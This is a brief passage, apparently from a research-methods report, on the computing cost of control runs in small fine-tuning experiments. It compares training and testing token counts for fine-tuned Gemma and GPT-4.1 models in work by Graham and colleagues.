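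The controls need not take much computing in small fine-tuning experiments. Graham and colleagues trained 16 versions of Gemma in about 1.3 hours of computing time on a single graphics processor. Testing can take more computing than training. Their 22 fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 used about 3 million tokens of training data, while the final round of tests used about 199 million, including the judge's. A team rotating topics across five models would probably use most of its computing to test all five.
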